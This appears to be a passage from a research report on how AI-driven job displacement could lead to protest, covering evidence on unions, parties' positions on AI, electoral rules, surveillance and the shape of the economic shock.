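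There is less evidence on strikes. Balcázar (2022), in *Unions and robots*, studied American congressional districts from 2004 to 2014. One extra robot per 1,000 workers reduced union membership in a district by about 700 and made its representative slightly less likely to vote as unions wanted, but had no detectable effect on strikes. American strikes were already rare by then, so they could not have fallen much further.

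Neither study tested whether protest becomes more disorderly when unions are weak. A researcher could check whether a larger share of demonstrations turn into riots in regions with low union density. But the regional union data end in 2018 and ACLED's coverage of most of Western Europe starts in 2020, so the researcher would have to assume that density changed little in between.

### Parties and blame

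Displaced workers may have less reason to riot if a party speaks for them, and whom that party blames may determine whom they direct their anger at. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) examined 1.5 million speeches given in 33 national parliaments from January 2023 to April 2026. They classified the speeches with an AI model and checked a sample of its answers against human coders. Only 5,317 speeches, about one in 285, dealt with AI and work. But the share of AI speeches that touched on work rose from 18% in 2023 to 34% in early 2026.

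| Proposed response | Share of mentions |
|---|---|
| Investing in AI or encouraging its adoption | 55.2% |
| Regulating or restricting it | 21.8% |
| Training | 20.6% |
| Compensation | 2.3% |

The radical left is the clearest opponent. About nine in ten of its speeches that took a clear view described AI as a threat to work. Radical-right parties sounded much like conservatives, describing AI as an opportunity in at least 80% of such speeches and as a threat in about a third. (A speech could do both.)

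The radical right could still gain from AI job losses, as it did from robots, because a party can benefit from a grievance without naming its cause. Chueri and Törnberg point out that these parties have reasons to turn economic insecurity into arguments about immigration, national decline and treacherous elites. If they did this with AI, the resulting unrest might be attacks on housing for asylum seekers, and nobody would record it as unrest over AI.

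The study covers a period with little visible displacement, and Chueri and Törnberg expect that party positions could change quickly once displacement becomes more visible. Politicians' speeches in parliament may also differ from what they say at rallies. Governing parties were somewhat more positive about AI than opposition parties, so a party that campaigns against AI layoffs might soften its position in office.

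Electoral rules may affect which politicians take up job displacement. PoliSciData's *How Right-Wing Populists Win Over Vulnerable Workers* summarizes a 2026 study by González-Rostani, mainly of the United States and Germany. Workers in routine or automatable jobs were overrepresented among voters who switched to right-wing populists, including some who had supported the mainstream left. Populists built different coalitions and made different appeals under the two electoral systems. Two countries are too few to separate the effects of electoral rules from the effects of other differences between them.

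Electoral rules could still matter a good deal for a forecast. In Germany, a new party can enter parliament with 5% of the vote, which gives angry voters representation but little power. In the United States, an outsider usually has to take over one of the two main parties, which is harder but can lead straight to the presidency.

A modeler could easily add electoral rules, which are public for every democracy. Party positions on AI are harder to add because the record is short. Researchers could study party positions in older debates about imports and robots, and check whether protest was rarer where a large party had taken up the workers' cause.

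### Persuasion, surveillance and policing

AI could also persuade people to respond differently to job loss. A union could use a chatbot to recruit strikers, and an employer could use one to discourage workers from striking. But changing someone's mind about a policy is much easier than getting them to risk arrest, so chatbots that change people's opinions may still have little effect on protest.

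Surveillance could reduce unrest by helping the police find organizers. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that local unrest in China led to more government purchases of facial-recognition technology, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The result may not carry over to democracies, where courts and voters can limit how the police use such technology. Surveillance can also become a grievance, as it already has for some opponents of AI.

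In some past revolutions, governments fell because soldiers refused to fire on crowds. A government that policed with AI-run cameras and drones would need fewer people to obey its orders. AI could therefore reduce unrest while making it easier for a leader to end democratic rule. A forecaster who treated unrest and the loss of democracy as one outcome would miss this.

Persuasion and surveillance would both be hard to add to a model. Persuasive AI is too new to appear in the historical data. Surveillance has a longer record, but governments buy cameras where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could show more protest in heavily watched cities even if the cameras prevent some of it. For now, a forecaster can include these factors only as stated assumptions.

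### How the shock itself may differ

Rapid AI displacement could combine five features, each of which has at least a partial precedent.

| Feature | Closest precedent | How AI could differ |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The pandemic, when US unemployment reached nearly 15% in April 2020 | Most of the jobs would not come back |
| Many countries at once | The 2008 financial crisis | Output could rise instead of falling |
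| Missing hiring instead of layoffs | Industrial robots in Europe | Office workers would lose out, not factory workers |
| Urban graduates | Spain after 2008 | Their occupations might not recover with the economy |
| Output gains | Industrial robots | Gains and job losses could both be much larger |

Past data provide some evidence about each feature separately, but they include no case that combines them all. No country has permanently lost a large share of its office jobs within a few years while its economy grew quickly and its neighbors went through the same thing.

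The speed of job losses matters because an economy can absorb only so many displaced workers at a time. Suppose AI eliminates 6% of jobs and new employers can take on displaced workers equal to 1% of the workforce each year. If the losses are spread evenly over 12 years, all the displaced workers find new jobs along the way. If the losses take two years, 4% of the workforce is still without a job when they end. A model that includes only the total number of displaced workers would produce the same forecast for both cases. A modeler could easily use yearly losses minus yearly rehiring instead, but there are few examples of very fast, permanent losses from which to estimate the effect on unrest.

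Countries that suffer a shock together can't rely on healthy neighbors to buy their exports or take in their workers. Protest can also spread across borders, as it did in Europe in 1848 and the Arab world in 2011. Shared shocks also weaken the statistical evidence, because countries in the same crisis are not independent tests. If 30 countries went through both the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic, the data would provide closer to two independent observations than 60.

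The robot studies also offer evidence on jobs lost through reduced hiring. Agnolin and colleagues cite European research showing that automated industries shrank mainly because firms hired fewer people, not because they laid workers off. The measure that Anelli and colleagues used also counts people who would once have had those jobs. The gap of 1.5 million American white-collar jobs may therefore resemble the robot shock more than the China shock. If so, we would expect changes in voting before strikes, since people who were never hired have no employer to strike against. To detect this early, a model should include young graduates' employment in the jobs they trained for, as well as the unemployment rate.

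Urban graduates live close together and near the seats of government, which makes it easier for them to protest. In Spain, young people occupied city squares in 2011, when youth unemployment was above 40%. The protests were largely peaceful, and within a few years a new party, Podemos, had won over many of the movement's supporters. This outcome was milder than Turchin predicts for displaced elites, but Spain's proportional voting system may have helped by giving a new party a quick way into parliament.

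Whether AI's output gains could pay for compensating displaced workers depends mostly on who receives the gains. Suppose AI displaces 5% of workers, all on average pay, in a country where wages make up 60% of GDP. Their lost pay equals 3% of GDP, and replacing three-quarters of it would cost 2.25%, about as much as the countries in Foster and Frieden's draft spent on all labor-market programs. If AI also raises GDP by 5% and the government collects 40% of the gain in tax, the extra revenue is 2% of GDP, nearly enough to cover that cost. If the gain goes to profits taxed at 15%, the extra revenue is only 0.75%.

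In past recessions, tax revenue fell as more people needed benefits, so it was hard to tell whether governments were unable or unwilling to compensate the unemployed. If AI displaces workers while the economy booms, a government might have the money to compensate them and still not do it. Those workers could resent this more than they would resent going without help in a recession, but the historical data doesn't show how much more.
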